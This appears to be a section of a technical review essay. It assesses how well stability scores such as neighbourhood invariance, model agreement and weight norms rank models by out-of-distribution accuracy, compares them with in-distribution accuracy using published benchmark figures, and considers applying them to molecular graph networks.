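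The table shows τ for one method of altering inputs per task. Images are altered with random combinations of edits, and text by replacing some words with others that a language model suggests. The last column is for the better of two versions of a competing score, which predicts that OOD accuracy equals the share of target inputs on which the model's confidence is above a threshold set using labelled source data.

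| Models and data | Invariance, ID | Invariance, OOD | Confidence, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet networks, most shifts | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet networks, adversarially chosen photographs | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Small photographs | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Digits | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Reviews, small networks | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, small networks | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
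| Entailment, RoBERTa | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

These correlations are strong for a score computed without labels, and most are only slightly weaker on OOD data than on ID data. They support using the score to rank models more than to predict their accuracy. Accuracy estimates based on invariance were off by an average of 31 points on the adversarially chosen photographs.

The study's design probably makes the score look better than it is, though. Ng and colleagues deliberately varied the quality of their models, for instance by giving some text models random wrong labels in training. A network trained on wrong labels is likely to be less accurate and less consistent. Such models are easy to rank, and ID accuracy would also reveal the problem.

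Comparing different architectures was also harder. When Ng and colleagues pooled the small text networks with RoBERTa, τ fell to 0.59 on reviews and 0.30 on entailment, below the confidence score's 0.66 and 0.64. A chemist choosing between SPE and SignNet would also be comparing different architectures.

### Which alterations to use

The score relies on the alterations preserving the correct answer. On digits, erasing random patches gave a τ of −0.14, and flipping and cropping gave −0.32. A flipped or half-erased digit may have no correct answer, so consistency on such images is not a useful measure of the model. Ng and colleagues propose checking whether an alteration makes the model's predictions much less certain on average. If it does, it has probably destroyed information about the label.

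Other choices mattered less. Using one altered copy per input worked nearly as well as using 100. Altering more of the words improved the ranking at first and then made it worse, but τ was still 0.42 for small networks on toy reviews when 85% of the words were altered.

Training with the same alterations used to compute the score could make the score less predictive. Among networks from a competition on predicting generalisation, training with flips and crops made little difference, even when flips and crops also defined the score. The effect was larger among ImageNet networks, where τ was 0.76 for normally trained networks and 0.65 for those trained with augmentation or other robustness methods. The study did not include networks trained specifically to optimise invariance, which would be a harder test.

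### Far from the training data

A model that gives the same answer for every input has perfect invariance, and Ng and colleagues call this the worst case for their score. They showed the problem with points inside and outside a sphere in 16 dimensions. They trained 200 small networks on points near the north pole, with up to 30% wrong labels, and tested them at increasing distances along the surface. The rank correlation between invariance and accuracy was high close to the training points, fell to about zero an eighth of the way round the sphere, and was negative on the far side. The confidence score showed almost the same pattern.

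On real text, the decline depended on the model. For small networks trained on general entailment data and tested on clinical notes, τ was only 0.08. For RoBERTa it was 0.46, compared with 0.73 on ordinary text, averaged the same way. Ng and colleagues call the drops for RoBERTa minor, but this one seems larger than that. On reviews of medicines, RoBERTa's τ remained at 0.82.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides an independent check with 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. It uses Spearman's correlation between the ranks of predicted and true accuracy, which tends to be higher than Kendall's τ for the same data. It reports results for neighbourhood invariance on the 27 image datasets. The correlation is above 0.7 on 15 of these, including most of the artificially corrupted ones and most variants of ImageNet, and negative on four.

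| Dataset | Shift | Invariance | Confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruption | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ObjectNet | Unusual settings | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen to fool a network | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Time and region | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | Experimental batch | −0.54 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
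| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | Hospital | −0.51 | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Waterbirds | Misleading background | −0.19 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Patient group | −0.79 | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Invariance's most telling failure is on RxRx1, where the more invariant models tended to be less accurate. Two other predictors ranked the models almost perfectly, so the ranking could be predicted. Perhaps some networks gave many cells from new batches the same few labels, which would raise invariance and lower accuracy, but Yu and colleagues don't test this.

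The failures on Waterbirds and CheXpert have a clearer cause. The test data are the birds or patients on which models do worst, usually because a spurious feature is associated with the wrong label. As in the two-feature example, a network that has learned to use the background will give the same wrong answer for every altered copy of a bird image. When Yu and colleagues divided another dataset by object category, where no spurious feature strongly predicted the label, the correlation for invariance stayed between 0.76 and 0.85 in every category.

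The Waterbirds and CheXpert figures need some caution. The 30 models for each dataset come from only two architectures with three kinds of pretraining each, repeated with five random seeds. With only six kinds of model, a misleading correlation can arise by chance. RxRx1 and Camelyon17 have 30 architectures each, so their negative correlations are better evidence.

The correlation for invariance also varied with the training method. It was 0.83 for ordinary training and slightly lower, between 0.73 and 0.80, for four methods meant to improve OOD generalisation on the same dataset, although predictors as a group did slightly better on models trained with those methods.

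*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites Ng and colleagues as evidence that neighbourhood invariance holds up in OOD settings where other methods fail. This is true for ImageNet-A and the medicine reviews but not in general, since confidence beat invariance on 16 of the 27 image datasets in *ODP-Bench*.

### Weight norms and sharpness

Stability scores that use a network's weights have much less support. Ng and colleagues also tried two norms of the weights, including the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value and goes into the product bound. Both norms had correlations near zero or negative with OOD accuracy, so the researchers left them out of their tables. This is unsurprising given the rescaling problem. Luo and colleagues write that Lipschitz continuity governs generalisation, including under shift. If it does, these norms estimate it too poorly to rank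 models.

Sharpness measures how much perturbing a network's weights, rather than its input, raises the training loss. A network can be sensitive to one kind of perturbation and not the other. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues made sharpness and norms standard subjects of comparison, and Dziugaite and colleagues are among those who have used sharpness to prove bounds. This work gives a reason to include sharpness in a ranking study under shift, but it can't replace such a study because it mainly concerns new data from the same distribution.

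The quantities in the older theory of Ben-David and colleagues don't predict performance under shift well either. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab examined many normally trained networks on three datasets, each with several domains, and found that the theory didn't tightly explain which networks generalised. They then looked for other measures, which lack a theoretical basis.

### ID accuracy, the simplest rival

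Any stability score should be judged against ID accuracy, which every modeller already has. Taori and colleagues plotted ID accuracy against accuracy on natural shifts, stretching both scales near 0% and 100%, and fitted a line to the ordinary networks. The share of variation the line explained was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for the two sets of video frames. On ImageNetV2, a stability score could therefore add almost nothing to what ID accuracy already shows about the ranking of these networks.

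Ng and colleagues took their ImageNet networks from the same collection. For the normally trained ones, neighbourhood invariance explained 0.68 of the variation in OOD accuracy, averaged over a somewhat wider set of shifts. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the shifts and scales differ, but they don't suggest that invariance is the better predictor. Neither Ng and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues list ID accuracy among their baselines. The closest baseline is their confidence score, which uses labelled source data to set its threshold.

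The linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy has exceptions. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet50 got wrong. Networks with lower ID accuracy than ResNet50 all score close to chance on it, while for better networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises steeply with ID accuracy. Invariance predicted accuracy on ImageNet-A well, with a correlation of 0.82. The linear relation must also fail when models with equal ID accuracy rely on different features, as in the two-feature example.

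Miller and colleagues proposed in 2021 using such lines to predict OOD accuracy. Fitting a line to accuracies requires some labelled target data, but Baek and colleagues found a way to avoid this in 2022 by measuring how often models agree with each other. If two models give the same answer on 80% of the inputs, their agreement is 80%, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. Where accuracies lie on a line, the agreements of pairs of models often lie on nearly the same line, so one can fit it without target labels.

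In *ODP-Bench*, agreement ranked models better than invariance did on 21 of the 27 image datasets. But agreement also failed badly on Camelyon17 and CheXpert, where its correlations were −0.64 and −0.53. Models that make the same mistake agree with each other, much as a single model can give the same wrong answer for every copy of an image. Agreement also requires several trained models, whereas invariance can be calculated for just one.

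### Does stability add anything to ID accuracy?

A stability score can correlate strongly with OOD accuracy and still be redundant, if it only reflects ID accuracy. A partial correlation tests for this. One fitted line predicts each model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy, and a second predicts its stability from its ID accuracy. The partial correlation is the correlation between the errors of these two predictions, the first of which is Taori and colleagues' effective robustness. It is positive if, among models with the same ID accuracy, the more stable ones tend to do better under shift.

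The formula needs only three ordinary correlations. Write S for stability, O for OOD accuracy and A for ID accuracy:

partial r = (r_SO − r_SA · r_OA) / √((1 − r_SA²)(1 − r_OA²)).

Take values close to those for ObjectNet. The line by Taori and colleagues implies a correlation of about 0.97 between ID and OOD accuracy, and Yu and colleagues found one of 0.88 between invariance and OOD accuracy. (They used different networks and kinds of correlation, so this is only an illustration.) The answer then depends on the missing correlation, the one between invariance and ID accuracy:

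| Correlation of invariance with ID accuracy | Partial correlation with OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | −0.55 |

A correlation of 0.88 between invariance and OOD accuracy therefore leaves open whether invariance is useful, useless or misleading as a predictor once ID accuracy is known. Neither team reports the correlation between ID accuracy and invariance on target images, which would settle this. Ng and colleagues report the closest figure, a τ of 0.85 between invariance and accuracy on ImageNet's own test data, but they measure that invariance on source images.

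Even a sizeable partial correlation could matter little in practice. With a correlation of 0.97, ID accuracy explains 94% of the variation in OOD accuracy. A partial correlation of 0.43 would explain about a fifth of the remaining 6%, or roughly one percentage point of the total variation.

If the ID test set is small, ID accuracy is an imprecise measure of how good a model is. A stability score can then seem to add information only because it is a second imprecise measure of the same quality. A careful study would use a large ID test set and check whether adding stability improves predictions on shifts not used to fit the line.

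The best available clue comes from the video results of Taori and colleagues. Adversarially trained networks, which are more stable by design, did better on video frames than their in-distribution accuracy predicted. Knowing that a network was trained for stability therefore helps somewhat in predicting its performance on video frames, but it added little on most other natural shifts.

### The same test for molecules

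The studies by Ng and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues cover images and text, not molecular graphs. The *DrugOOD* scores for eight networks give some indication of how well a simpler predictor, the ID score, works on molecules. The rank correlation between ID and OOD scores is 0.64 on scaffolds, 0.64 on assays and 0.32 on sizes, where SPE is excluded because its row is doubtful. These values depend heavily on BasisNet, which is worst or nearly worst everywhere. Without it, they fall to 0.46 on scaffolds, 0.50 on assays and −0.09 on sizes.

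ID accuracy therefore seems to leave more of the variation in OOD performance for a stability score to explain on molecules than on ImageNet. This may be partly because seven of the networks have such similar ID scores that noise determines their order. Testing a larger set of networks with clearly different ID scores would show whether this is part of the reason.

To run the test, a chemist could train a few hundred graph networks, make small edits to the unlabelled compounds in the target library and record how often each network's prediction changes. But a network that calls every compound active would have perfect invariance. Measuring the change in predicted probability wouldn't solve this problem, because a constant prediction doesn't change, but controlling for the ID score would expose it.

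Choosing the edits is the harder part. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a ten-degree rotation, but changing one atom in a molecule can sharply change its activity, which chemists call an activity cliff. As with the flipped digits, invariance ranks models badly when the edits don't preserve the label. Rewriting the same molecule in another valid form is safe, but it doesn't test a graph network, which already ignores how the atoms are numbered. Chemists would have to choose edits that usually preserve activity against the protein in question, and check them on pairs of compounds with measured activities before trusting the score.
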